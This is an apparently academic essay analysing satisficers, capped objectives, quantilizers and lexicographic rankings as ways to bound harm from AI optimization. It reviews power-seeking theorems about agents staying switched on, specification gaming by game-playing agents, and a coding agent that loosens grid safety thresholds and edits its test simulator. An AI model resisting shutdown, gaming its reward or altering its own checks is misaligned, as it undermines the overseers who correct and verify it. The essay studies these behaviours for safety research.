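So far, the danger has come from particular plans, such as building a helper. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a more general argument, based on how many outcomes an agent can reach. Suppose an agent can bring about three outcomes, two of which need it to keep operating and one of which needs it to shut down. Exactly one of the three is satisfactory, but we don't know which. In two of the three possible cases, the satisficer keeps operating. It doesn't have to value survival, because it keeps operating only to reach the satisfactory outcome.

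Turner and Tadepalli use the example of Pac-Man, where the player can stay alive to reach a cherry or an apple, or die at once to a nearby ghost. They give the three outcomes utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in every possible order and set the satisficer's threshold at 3, so two outcomes are always satisfactory. The satisficer picks between those two at random. In two of the six orders, both fruits are satisfactory, so it always stays alive. In the other four, death and one fruit are satisfactory, so it is as likely to die as to survive.

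They call a way of making decisions "retargetable" if swapping the utilities of outcomes can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. An agent that always chose death, whatever its utilities, would not be retargetable. Their theorem for satisficers has these conditions:

- The agent chooses from a finite set C of lotteries over finitely many outcomes, where a lottery is a list of each outcome's probability.
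- It has a fixed threshold, and picks uniformly at random among the lotteries in C whose expected utility is at least that high.
- A and B are parts of C, and B contains n copies of A. Swapping outcomes in pairs turns A into each copy, and the swap that produces one copy leaves the other copies unchanged.
- Each of these swaps also leaves C as a whole unchanged.

The theorem is about the versions of a utility function that result from shuffling its utilities among the outcomes. For any utility function, the number of versions that make the satisficer more likely to choose from B than from A is at least n times the number that make A more likely. Versions that make A and B equally likely count on neither side. Turner and Tadepalli prove the same for probability distributions over utility functions.

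Lowering the threshold does not help with this problem. Suppose n outcomes require the agent to operate and one requires it to shut down, and every order of the utilities is equally likely. By symmetry, the agent is equally likely to end up at any outcome, so it shuts down with probability 1/(n + 1). This probability is the same whether one outcome is satisfactory or all of them are, and it is the same for a maximizer. If growth raises the number of operating outcomes from 2 to 99, the chance of shutdown falls from a third to 1%.

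The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer a satisficer to a capped maximizer. Turner and Tadepalli prove the same result for an agent that picks at random among tied best options, as a capped maximizer might. The agent chooses randomly between final outcomes, not individual actions, and then competently brings about the one it chose. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination, as opposed to turning the steering wheel at random.

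A different tie-breaking rule would change the result. Suppose the satisficer shuts down whenever shutdown is satisfactory. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0 and a threshold of 3, it shuts down in four of the six orders, and if every outcome is satisfactory, it always shuts down. A modest threshold does help with this agent. The theorem doesn't cover this case because the agent treats shutdown differently from other outcomes with the same utility.

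### Does counting predict anything?

Turner and Tadepalli state that their results don't prove that people will build AIs that seek power over the world. The results are no cause for concern if the AI shares human interests, and they don't apply if its decisions aren't retargetable. The theorem is about what share of the shuffled versions of a utility function lead to a given behaviour. Using it as a forecast also requires assuming that training is about as likely to produce one shuffled version as another.

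Thorstad mainly objects to this assumption. He aims his objections at an earlier theorem by Turner and other colleagues about optimal agents, but he expects many of them to apply to its successors. In his 2026 paper, he imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. He could also blackmail or murder her, and most ways of shuffling his values among these outcomes would favour a crime. But this doesn't make him likely to commit one, because his upbringing did not make the shuffled values as likely as his own. In his 2024 paper, he objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about an agent's designers, when the useful question is what will happen given the choices designers actually make.

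Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how the options are described. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, then by the same counting argument most agents will go there and stay. In the three-outcome example, replacing shutdown with three kinds of sheep-counting would leave three harmless outcomes and two that require the agent to remain active in the world. With one satisfactory outcome among the five, the agent would choose a harmless one 60% of the time instead of 33%. He argues that anyone who finds this a silly way to make an AI safe should also doubt the original count.

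These objections seem to rule out using the theorem to estimate how often real agents will resist shutdown. They are weaker where designers have given no guidance. People who train an AI to make 9 units of output will test whether it makes them, but they may never test what it does to wetlands. There is then less reason to expect training to favour harmless outcomes, though also no reason to expect it to treat all outcomes equally.

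Even if an agent would stay switched on, it also wouldn't necessarily take things from people. It might just keep operating a wind farm. Thorstad calls this kind of problem "premise shifting", because the theorem is about keeping options open and the worry is about human disempowerment.

Christian Tarsney defends a more limited claim in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. In his simplest definition, one position gives an agent more power than another if it offers every lottery the other does and at least one more. Tarsney proves that a maximizer with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the more powerful position. If the larger set of lotteries extends the smaller one in every direction, the maximizer is almost certain to choose the more powerful position, and will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it.

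Real options are seldom related like this, because each usually closes off something that another leaves open. Tarsney also considers cases where the larger set contains only a relabelled copy of the smaller one, much as in the counting argument. For these cases, he can prove only that a random maximizer is at least as likely to choose the larger set as the smaller one, and he gives an example in which the two are equally likely. He concludes that the pursuit of power may often be a poor predictor of what an agent will do, but a better one for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

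His results are for agents that maximize expected utility, including a capped maximizer, which would use resources to gain more power as long as the power made it more certain of its 9 units. A satisficer that can already reach its threshold gains nothing from a wider set of options, so it has no reason to take risks to get one. In this respect, the satisficer is safer if its threshold is easy to reach.

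### Must a satisficer spare what costs nothing to spare?

Moral philosophers have studied a similar problem in people. Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends on how good its consequences are. In its usual form, it requires people to do whatever has the best consequences, so buying a spare pair of shoes is wrong if the money could do more good elsewhere. In 1984, Michael Slote proposed a much less demanding version, satisficing consequentialism, in which the consequences need only be good enough.

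Satisficing also permits some terrible acts. *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* (Slater, 2023) recounts a case by the philosopher Tim Mulgan in which a trolley carrying ten people is heading for a cliff. A bystander can stop it by pushing a heavy sandbag onto the track, or by shooting a man called Bob so that his body falls onto the track. Shooting Bob saves ten people but kills one, so it achieves about 90% of the possible good. If 90% is good enough, the bystander may shoot Bob even though the sandbag is available. *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (Bradley, 2006) formulates several versions of the view and argues that all of them permit people to bring about a worse outcome to prevent a better one.

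Similarly, in the wetland example, if 10 units of output are good enough, an agent with a budget of 15 may leave no wetland even when it could leave 5 units with no extra work.

Chappell solves this by limiting how much burden a person must accept instead of how good the outcome must be. On this view, an act is permissible if every alternative that does more good is both unacceptably burdensome and more burdensome than the act itself. People may therefore do less than the best only to avoid too great a burden, and they must make any improvement that adds no burden. If the sandbag is no harder to push than the trigger is to pull, the bystander must push the sandbag. Chappell measures burdens in willpower instead of money or welfare. For example, donating savings to charity takes more willpower than leaving in place a transfer of the same amount that one set up while sleepwalking.

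If an agent applied Chappell's rule to everything people value, the rule would protect any attribute omitted from the target that the agent could spare without extra effort. The agent could not choose the state with 10 units of output and no wetland if it could have the wetland too for the same effort. This would hold however large the budget grew, and designers wouldn't need to set a target for the wetland. But the rule depends on how much good each option does, so the wetland must count for something in the agent's ranking. If designers also leave the wetland out of the ranking, as they would by using the proxy min(x, 10), the two states tie and the rule permits both.

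When avoiding harm takes extra resources, the protection depends on the ceiling, which is the largest burden the agent must accept. In an earlier example, a clean production method used 12 units of resources, and a dirty one used 10 but destroyed 4 units of wetland. If the burden is resource use, the agent may use the dirty method under a ceiling of 11 but must use the clean one under a ceiling of 12. If the ceiling is instead 10% of the budget R, it rises as the budget grows, so the agent may use the dirty method at R = 100 but must use the clean one once R reaches 120.

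Slater argues that a ceiling on effort still permits murder in some cases. Suppose morality requires no effort in a given situation, and shooting Bob is slightly easier than pushing the sandbag. Doing nothing and pushing the sandbag are then both permissible, but so is shooting Bob, because nothing else that takes so little effort does as much good. The dirty method with a ceiling of 11 is a milder case of the same kind. Chappell anticipates part of the problem by letting the ceiling rise when slightly more effort would do a huge amount of good. Slater considers two amendments to the view and argues that they either still permit such acts or again ask too much of people.

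If effort is no hardship for a machine, its designers don't need to worry about asking too much of it, so they could avoid Slater's cases by setting the ceiling very high. But the agent would then have to keep using nearly everything it can reach to move the world up its ranking. If the ranking always rises with the things it includes, Theorem 1 applies again, and whatever the ranking leaves out falls to its minimum.

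## What does a quantilizer do with a surplus?

A satisficer may meet its target with a plan that no sensible person would try. The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a remedy in a 2016 paper on quantilizers, agents that look for a good result among the kinds of plan a trusted source might choose. A quantilizer needs an objective, a fraction q between 0 and 1, and a base distribution, which gives the probability D(a) that the trusted source, such as a human engineer, would choose plan a. It then takes four steps:

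1. Rank all the plans by expected score.
2. Start from the top and add up the probabilities D(a) until they reach q.
3. Discard every plan below that point.
4. Draw one of the remaining plans at random, in proportion to D(a).

If engineers are equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks one of the 10 highest-scoring plans at random. With q = 1, it copies the engineers. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer restricted to plans that engineers might choose.

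*New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of an AI told to cure cancer. It could lower cancer rates by giving people some other fatal illness first. That plan might score highly under a badly specified objective, but if it is very improbable under the base distribution, a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it.

### Harms that nobody thought to mention

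Taylor proved that a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm under the base distribution. Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer picks plan a, and let h(a) be the harm the plan does, which is never negative. A discarded plan has Q(a) = 0. A plan that falls wholly within the top fraction has Q(a) = D(a)/q, because dividing by q makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1. A plan on the boundary may count only in part, which lowers its probability. So for every plan,

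Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all plans gives

Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)h(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the base distribution's.

The proof assumes only that h is never negative, so the bound holds even if the quantilizer has no information about h and its designers don't know what h measures. In the wetland example, h can be the amount of wetland a plan destroys, although the objective includes only output. The same bound holds for the loss of birdsong, clean water or anything else the designers forgot.

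Suppose engineers' plans destroy 0.002 units of wetland on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 then destroys at most 100 times as much on average, or 0.2 units. The same factor limits the chance of destroying the whole wetland. If engineers would choose a plan that does so one time in 100,000, the quantilizer chooses one at most one time in 1,000. A maximizer has no such limit, because it always takes the top plan, even if engineers would choose that plan only once in a billion times.

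No other strategy with the same guarantee scores higher. If a strategy gave some plan a probability above D(a)/q, a harm that only this plan caused would break the bound. The quantilizer gives the best plans all the probability this limit allows and the rest none. The forum post *When to use quantilization* warns that other mixtures of imitation and optimization can lose the guarantee. For example, an agent that maximizes its score minus a penalty for unusual plans tends to settle on one plan, which might do unlimited hidden harm.

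### Adding a cap

With a capped objective, many plans can tie for the top score, so the tie-breaking rule matters. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, follows Taylor in letting designers put tied plans in any order. Suppose 30% of engineers' plans make at least 10 units of output and therefore tie under min(x, 10). With q = 0.01, an unlucky order could fill the top 1% with plans that drain the wetland.

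Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives a formula that avoids this. Let M be the lowest score for which the plans scoring above M have a total probability of at most q. The quantilizer then picks each plan with the following probability:

| Score of plan a | Probability of choosing it |
|---|---|
| Above M | D(a)/q |
| Exactly M | (D(a)/q) × (q − D(above M)) / D(exactly M) |
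| Below M | 0 |

Here D(above M) and D(exactly M) are the total base probabilities of the plans in those groups. Tied plans share the remaining probability in proportion to D(a), so the quantilizer breaks ties the way the trusted source would.

What follows is a derivation from this formula, not a published result. Let p be the fraction of the base distribution that reaches the cap, and suppose that p is greater than q. M must then be the cap itself, since the plans above any lower score would have a total probability of more than q. No plan scores above the cap, so D(above M) is 0 and D(exactly M) is p. Each plan that reaches the cap gets the probability

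(D(a)/q) × (q/p) = D(a)/p.

When p is greater than q, the result no longer depends on q. The agent draws from all the plans that reach the cap, choosing each with the same probability as engineers who insisted on reaching it would, and the multiplier on harm falls from 1/q to 1/p. When p equals q, the two multipliers are equal. When p is below q, the cap makes no difference and the multiplier remains 1/q.

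To see the effect of growth, suppose that engineers divide the budget R between output and wetland and that every split is equally likely. The fraction that reaches 10 units is then p = 1 − 10/R. With q = 0.01:

| Budget R | Harm multiplier, uncapped | Harm multiplier, capped | Average wetland, uncapped | Average wetland, capped | Average wetland, engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100 | 3 | 0.075 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
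| 20 | 100 | 2 | 0.1 | 5 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.11 | 0.5 | 45 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.01 | 5 | 495 | 500 |

The uncapped quantilizer leaves the wetland half a percent of the budget, however large the budget is. Once the economy is rich, the capped quantilizer leaves the wetland nearly as much as the engineers would. As p approaches 1, the capped quantilizer copies the base distribution. *When to use quantilization* reaches the same conclusion about any completely flat objective, since an agent gains nothing by departing from the base distribution and could lose something.

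The cap also removes the advantage of extreme plans. Suppose that 1% of engineers' plans wreck the wetland and make 10,000 units of output, far more than any other plan. Without the cap, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks only from those plans, so it wrecks the wetland every time. With the cap, 10,000 units score no more than 10. If half of all plans reach the cap, the quantilizer wrecks the wetland 2% of the time.

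All this assumes that plans tie exactly. If the agent is uncertain how plans will score, their expected scores differ and the ties disappear, as they do for a capped maximizer. The quantilizer then goes back to drawing from the top 1%, which now contains the most thoroughly checked plans. Treating all plans with an expected score of at least 9.9 as equally good restores the ties. The agent is then a satisficer that breaks ties by sampling from the base distribution, and p is the fraction of the engineers' plans that meet the threshold.

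### When the trusted source is careless

The bound compares the quantilizer with the base distribution, so it guarantees little if the base distribution is harmful. Suppose 20% of engineers' plans drain the wetland and, while the budget is tight, only those plans reach 10 units. Then p is 0.2, and the capped quantilizer drains the wetland every time. If growth raises p to 0.8 and the share of draining plans doesn't change, the chance of draining the wetland falls to at most 25%. When every plan reaches the cap, the chance is 20%, the engineers' own rate, and further growth doesn't lower it.

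Carey states the condition on the base distribution more exactly. True performance is the sum of an explicit reward, which the designers wrote down, and an implicit reward, which they left out. The designers' demonstrations must reflect the implicit reward well enough that the expected implicit loss in them is at most some number k. If the implicit reward is never positive, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected explicit reward minus k/q.

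For a capped quantilizer, with p at least q, that guarantee becomes 10 − k/p. Copying the engineers guarantees their average score minus k. If half of their plans reach the cap (p = 0.5) and their average score is 7, the capped quantilizer has the better guarantee as long as k is below 3. When k = 1, it guarantees 8 and imitation guarantees 6, but when k = 4, the guarantees fall to 2 and 3. An agent should therefore optimize only when people's hidden losses are already fairly small, and otherwise imitate them.

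The bound also depends on harm never being negative. Suppose half of the engineers' plans add 3 units of wetland and half remove 3, so the average change is zero. If the plans that remove wetland produce more output, the quantilizer may remove 3 units every time. Counting only the losses gives a valid bound, but the engineers' average loss is then 1.5 units, and the bound is 100 times that, or 150 units, which is far more than the whole wetland. MIRI likewise reports that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences.

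Carey proves that the best strategy depends on which surprises are possible:

| What the designers left out | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Losses of any size, but limited gains | Quantilizing |
| Gains of any size, but limited losses | Maximizing or imitating, depending on the numbers |
| Gains and losses of any size | Imitating |

*When to use quantilization* considers the last row the right model for a fully general, autonomous task, because people's actions have complex effects far into the future. The first row might fit some narrower tasks, but the post leaves that question to experiments.

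### A base distribution from a poorer world

Growth makes a base distribution go out of date. Suppose designers record how engineers work at R = 15 and use those records as the base distribution at R = 1,000. Plans that depend on newer technology have zero probability, so the quantilizer never uses them, which is safe but wasteful.

Old plans can also have new effects. "Accept the cheapest bid" might be harmless while contractors use shovels but drain the wetland once they use fleets of machines. The theorem still holds, because it compares the quantilizer with engineers who follow the same plans in the new world. But nobody has watched engineers do that, so the designers no longer know how much harm to expect from the engineers, which is the number that the bound multiplies. The designers can collect new records as the economy grows, but only while people still do the work, because records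 made after machines take over show what machines do.

The same problem affects delegation. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer can avoid the satisficer's tendency to build a maximizer, since doing so may be very unlikely under the base distribution. If engineers would build one only once in a million times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most once in 10,000. But if engineers come to delegate most of their work to powerful AI agents, building one is an ordinary plan and the bound no longer keeps it rare. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue more generally in *Embedded Agency* that a quantilizer has no particular reason to make its successors quantilizers too. They also ask where designers would get a trustworthy distribution.

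Turner and Tadepalli extend their counting argument to quantilizers with a uniform base distribution, which treats every outcome alike. Such an agent can favour staying switched on in the same way as a satisficer. Choosing randomly among the best outcomes doesn't prevent this, so any protection has to come from the habits of the trusted source that supplies the base distribution.

### Many choices in a row

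A quantilizer that makes n separate choices can multiply the chance of a harm by as much as (1/q)^n. Suppose it decides each day whether to open a sluice, with q = 0.5. Engineers open the sluice at random on half of all days, and opening it raises output slightly. The wetland dries out only if the sluice stays open for 30 days in a row. Over a given 30 days, the engineers have about a one in a billion chance of drying it out. The quantilizer opens the sluice every day, so it is certain to dry out the wetland. This multiplies the chance of harm by 2³⁰, the maximum the formula allows.

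If each open day did separate damage, the multiplier would stay at 2, because the bound would apply to each day's damage and the total would be the sum across days. The danger comes from harms that depend on a combination of individually ordinary choices.

The agent could instead treat the whole 30-day schedule as a single choice and draw from the better half of all schedules. The multiplier would then be 2 even for harms from combinations, but the sluice would be open on only about 17 days on average. The forum post *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions and gives a polynomial-time algorithm, so planning a whole sequence this way need not be much harder than ordinary optimization.

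A cap also helps with repeated choices, because each choice can then multiply the risk by up to 1/p instead of 1/q. Growth helps further by raising p. If p stayed at 0.9, a hundred choices could multiply the risk by about 38,000. For the earlier engineers, p is 1 − 10/R. Suppose the budget grows by 3% a year and the agent makes one choice a year. If it starts when R is 100, the multiplier for all future years never exceeds about 34. If it starts when R is 20, the multiplier can reach about 500 million, because the choices made in the first few decades are much riskier. An uncapped quantilizer with q = 0.01 can reach 10,000 after two choices, whenever it starts.

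### Who sets q?

To choose q, designers need to know how often the base distribution causes a disaster. If engineers cause a disaster in one of every million attempts and people will accept one in a thousand, q can be as low as 0.001. But a rate as low as one in a million is hard to measure, and if the true rate were one in ten thousand, the same q would allow a disaster in up to one of every ten attempts.

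Demski and Garrabrant regard q as a risky control because lowering it seems to improve performance while the risk grows unseen, perhaps until a sudden failure. Competing firms would have a reason to keep lowering it. Under a cap, that reason disappears once p exceeds q, because every value of q up to p produces the same behaviour. At R = 100, for example, lowering q from 0.01 to 0.0001 adds no output and no harm, though the designer could still raise the cap.

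Building a quantilizer also takes some work. Sampling is enough for moderate values of q. An agent can draw 1,000 plans from the base distribution, keep the best 10 and pick one of those at random, which raises no plan's probability by more than a factor of 100. For q = one in a billion, each choice would take a billion samples, so the agent would need a more direct search. In a discussion on the newsletter of the research organization Forethought, one participant says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

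### Tests in games and with faulty rewards

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the explicit reward differed from what the designer wanted:

- In Mountain Car, a car between two hills should reach the finish quickly, but the agent's reward is for being far to the right.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot should move forward without falling, but its reward is for leaning forward.
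- In Video Pinball, the agent should score without trapping the ball between two bumpers, but its reward is simply the score.

Carey trained agents to imitate either all the human demonstrations or only the best fraction q of them (the quantilizers), and compared both with agents trained to maximize the explicit reward. The maximizers exploited the faulty reward in all three games: the car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned over and fell, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers in every game.

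Quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was much better than the imitator, but those with larger q were not. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The theory suggested the reverse, since only Video Pinball meets the condition that everything the designer left out is a loss. Too little data may be part of the reason. Carey had 380 demonstrations of pinball, and the best 1% of those is about four games. In practice, a quantilizer learns from a sample and imitates it imperfectly, and the theorem doesn't cover either source of error.

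In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study agents whose reward signal is sometimes wrong. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward. They measure an agent's loss by comparing it with an agent that knows the true rewards, and prove that if any kind of error is possible, every agent's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst agent.

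Everitt and colleagues argue that an agent based on quantilization may be more robust if faulty states are rare and good ones are common, because it chooses at random among the many states that seem good. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 states have a true reward of at least 0.5, and that 5 others are worthless but seem perfect. An agent that maximizes observed reward may well go to one of the 5. An agent that picks uniformly among the 505 states that seem to be worth at least 0.5 makes that mistake about 1% of the time. An agent that maximizes observed reward capped at 0.5, and breaks ties at random, chooses in the same way. Growth helps here if it adds good states faster than faulty ones.

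### The penalty that developers already use

Developers of language models already use a similar limit when they train a model with reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards. They often keep the model close to its pretrained version, as *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) notes. The paper analyses an agent that maximizes λ times its expected score minus a penalty for moving away from a base distribution. A larger λ means stronger optimization.

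The paper's main result concerns objectives that depend only on outcomes. Under its assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing such an objective causes a catastrophe unless the objective contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. In one example, a coding agent that runs a power grid has to reduce outages. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and edits the simulator that is supposed to test its work. Random behaviour would have been safe in this model, because only a competent agent can cause the harm.

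A second result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, is more hopeful. However little information the designers supply, the agent can do better than the starting point with some proxy and some value of λ, provided that some of the best starting policies are better than others in the actual environment. The theorem doesn't include a method for finding that λ, and Marklund and colleagues accept that limits on capability also limit how valuable an AI system can be.

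Under this penalty, the agent's best distribution gives each plan a probability proportional to D(a)e^(λ × score). Unlike a quantilizer, the agent can therefore become likely to choose a plan with a high enough score, however rarely the base distribution would choose it. Suppose λ = 1 and the base distribution would choose a harmful plan once in a billion times. If that plan scores 30 points more than every other plan, and the others all score the same, the agent chooses it more than 99.9% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose it at most once in 10 million times.

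A cap closes most of this gap. If the score can't exceed 10, no plan has a weight above D(a)e^(10λ). If a share p of the base distribution reaches the cap, those plans have a combined weight of p·e^(10λ), so the total weight is at least that much. No plan's probability can therefore exceed D(a)/p, whatever λ is. If half of the base distribution reaches the cap, the agent chooses the harmful plan at most twice in a billion times. Developers who capped the reward could therefore get the capped quantilizer's guarantee from a training method they already use, to the extent that training finds the best distribution. The base distribution would be a pretrained model, which has learned from all sorts of text, so its plans aren't necessarily those of a careful engineer.

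### Is the safety worth the lost performance?

Cross and colleagues argue from their theorems about catastrophic proxies for developing designs such as quantilizers instead of relying only on training before deployment. They suggest that such systems might be easier to control or redirect once people discover the objective is wrong. They don't prove that quantilizers are safe in their model, but a guarantee follows from their set-up. Suppose β is again the limit on how often the proxy is badly wrong, and the quantilizer's base distribution is the one the designers tested on. The probability that the quantilizer ends up in a state where the proxy is badly wrong is then below β/q. With β = 0.0001 and q = 0.01, that is less than 1%.

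Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is more sceptical. It predicts that limits on optimization will reduce performance significantly and are unlikely to be worth the loss.

How much performance a quantilizer gives up depends on the task. If the scores of engineers' plans follow a normal distribution, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 averages about 2.7 standard deviations above the engineers' mean. Lowering q to one in a million raises this average only to about 4.9, but it raises the harm multiplier from 100 to a million. Either setting would disappoint anyone who wants a cure for cancer, because human researchers' plans include hardly any cures to select. *When to use quantilization* makes the related point that imitation can produce an AI that thinks like people but faster, not one that thinks better. For tasks of this kind, DeepMind's assessment seems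 right.

It is less convincing for a capped objective that people can already meet. When p is at least q, every plan the quantilizer draws reaches the cap, so it scores as well as a maximizer on that objective. It gives up only output above the cap, which the designers said they didn't need. Economic growth should move more tasks into this group, since richer engineers reach a fixed target more often. But if people keep raising the target so that only the best 1% of engineers' plans reach it, p stays at 0.01 and the harm multiplier stays at 100, however rich the economy becomes.

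## Can the leftover freedom be given a purpose?

A capped quantilizer uses its surplus the way its base distribution would. Designers could instead add a second criterion to break ties in the capped objective. At R = 15, a triangle of states ties for the highest score under the proxy min(x, 10). If the second criterion favors a larger wetland, the optimizer chooses the corner (10, 5). At R = 100, it chooses (10, 90).

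This is a lexicographic ordering, named after the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. It ranks two lists of scores by the first entry that differs (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025, *Beyond Scalar Rewards*). The version with caps, called thresholded lexicographic ordering, clips every objective except the last at a threshold, so that all values beyond the threshold count as equal (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024, *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*).

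The wetland's protection depends on capping the objective. In *A Theory of Justice*, the philosopher Rawls (1999) ranks a principle of equal liberty above one for economic and social inequalities. He warns that lower principles never take effect unless the higher ones have definite requirements that a society can fully meet. Equal liberty might satisfy this condition. If the principle of utility, which is to maximize total satisfaction, came first, everything ranked below it would have no effect.

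The wetland criterion also has no effect if x comes first without a cap, because output is then highest only at x = R, which leaves no wetland. Putting 1 − e^(−x/5) first has the same result, and so does min(x, 10) + 0.000001x, because even a millionth of a point on the first criterion outranks any amount of wetland. For such objectives, strict priority is worse for the wetland than a simple weighted sum. At R = 100, a maximizer of 1 − e^(−x/5) + 0.001y stops at about 26.5 units of output and leaves about 73.5 units of wetland, whereas ranking the output term first leaves none.

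Doubt about whether the objective has been met also breaks ties between actions, since more checking always raises the expected score a little. Treating actions as tied when their values differ by less than some tolerance can restore the ties. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed agents that find the actions within a tolerance τ of the best for a first reward, then choose among them to pursue a second. They proved that one family of these agents learns the lexicographically best behaviour, but the proof requires τ to be smaller than any real difference between two actions' values. A tolerance that small allows for estimation errors but doesn't stop the checking, so designers would have to deliberately choose a larger one to stop it.

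In the earlier example, where each unit of checking halves a 1% chance of failure, a tolerance of 0.01 points out of 10 lets the optimizer stop checking after about 3.3 units, whatever its budget. A 5-unit wetland can therefore survive once R passes about 18.3. But tolerances can add up over a long task. If the agent values each step 1% less than the one before, it can lose up to a whole point in total from a tolerance of 0.01 per step.

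Tercan and Prabhu distinguish a threshold ("get there in 30 minutes") from slack ("at most 20% slower than the fastest I could"). Even without a cap, an optimizer that may fall 20% short of the maximum output needs to produce only 0.8R, which leaves 3 units for the wetland at R = 15 and 20 at R = 100. The cap leaves 5 and 90. Slack leaves more than the cap only when R is below 12.5.

A second criterion can also be incomplete. If birdsong draws on the same budget but the criterion includes only the wetland, Theorem 1 applies to the second criterion too, and the optimizer gives the whole surplus to the wetland and none to birdsong.

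### Putting protection first

Designers can instead rank protection above the task. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) proposes that privacy, legality and consent should sometimes filter out actions before the system weighs helpfulness against style. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks honesty and minimum impact above the assigned task.

Shakerinava and colleagues study an extreme case, in which any chance of an unsafe outcome, however small, outweighs any reward. They prove that a single number cannot represent such preferences, so the agent needs two scores, one for the probability of safety and one for the reward it expects if the outcome is safe. But if every extra unit of resources makes the wetland slightly safer, this agent spends its whole budget guarding the wetland and produces nothing, so doubt now leads it to neglect the task rather than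 the wetland.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* uses large but finite weights. Its proof relies on the task's score staying between −B and B, so that a large enough weight on honesty outweighs any possible gain in task score. This bound therefore lets an ordinary weighted sum give protection priority over the task.

### Changing no more than necessary

A second criterion doesn't have to name the wetland if it tells the optimizer to avoid needless change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an "efficient robot" that cannot choose a state if some other feasible state scores at least as well on the proxy, changes no attribute by more, and changes at least one attribute by less. They combine this rule with uncapped proxies, but it also works with a capped proxy such as min(x, 10).

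Suppose the robot starts with 8 units of output and 4 of wetland, and R = 12. To reach the cap it has to convert 2 units of wetland, so it goes to (10, 2). With R = 13, it can use the idle unit first, so it goes to (10, 3). With R = 14 or more, it goes to (10, 4). At R = 15, the states (11, 4), (10, 5) and (10, 3) also score 10, but each involves more change than (10, 4).

Without the cap, the efficient robot would still convert the whole wetland, because every unit converted raises output and so none of the change is needless.

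Their "impact-minimizing robot" holds every omitted attribute at its starting value and optimizes the proxy within whatever room is left. It keeps the wetland at 4 units throughout and accepts only 9 units of output at R = 13. The table gives the final states, with their value to people if true utility is √x + √y. The starting state is worth 4.83. (Above R = 14 the impact-minimizing robot could also make more than 10 units, but the table assumes that it stops there.)

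| Budget R | Efficient robot | Value | Impact-minimizing robot | Value | Best feasible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | (10, 2) | 4.58 | (8, 4) | 4.83 | 4.90 |
| 13 | (10, 3) | 4.89 | (9, 4) | 5.00 | 5.10 |
| 14 | (10, 4) | 5.16 | (10, 4) | 5.16 | 5.29 |
| 15 | (10, 4) | 5.16 | (10, 4) | 5.16 | 5.48 |
| 80 | (10, 4) | 5.16 | (10, 4) | 5.16 | 12.65 |

At R = 12, the efficient robot leaves people worse off than they started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small changes by an efficient robot help people if the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivity, those where a little more is worth most relative to the resources it uses. At (8, 4), a little more wetland is worth 0.25 per unit and a little more output about 0.18, so the designers chose the wrong attribute for the proxy.

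The result also depends on the starting state. The definition measures change from the state the robot is in when it receives its proxy. If the robot goes to (10, 2) at R = 12 and people issue the same proxy again at R = 15, it stays at (10, 2), because the loss is now part of the starting state. If it still measured change from (8, 4), it would have to restore the 2 missing units, provided the wetland can be restored.

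Both robots must observe the wetland, although the proxy doesn't include it, but neither needs information about how much people value it. The efficient robot has to measure how far each plan would change every attribute, and the impact-minimizing robot also has to be able to keep those attributes constant. If a robot's sensors record the wetland's area but not its birds, a road through the nesting site registers as no change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell regard this as a fundamental difficulty, since the set of things to leave alone is presumably large and unknown.

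A robot that could hold everything else constant would be better without a cap. At R = 80 it would go to (76, 4), worth 10.72 to people, about twice as much as (10, 4). The cap is useful when the robot's control or sensors are imperfect, because a robot that needs only 10 units has less reason to disturb anything.

### What fixing the status quo forgoes

Even (76, 4) is worth less than the equal split, (40, 40). People would like more wetland as they become richer, but a rule against change keeps it at 4 units forever.

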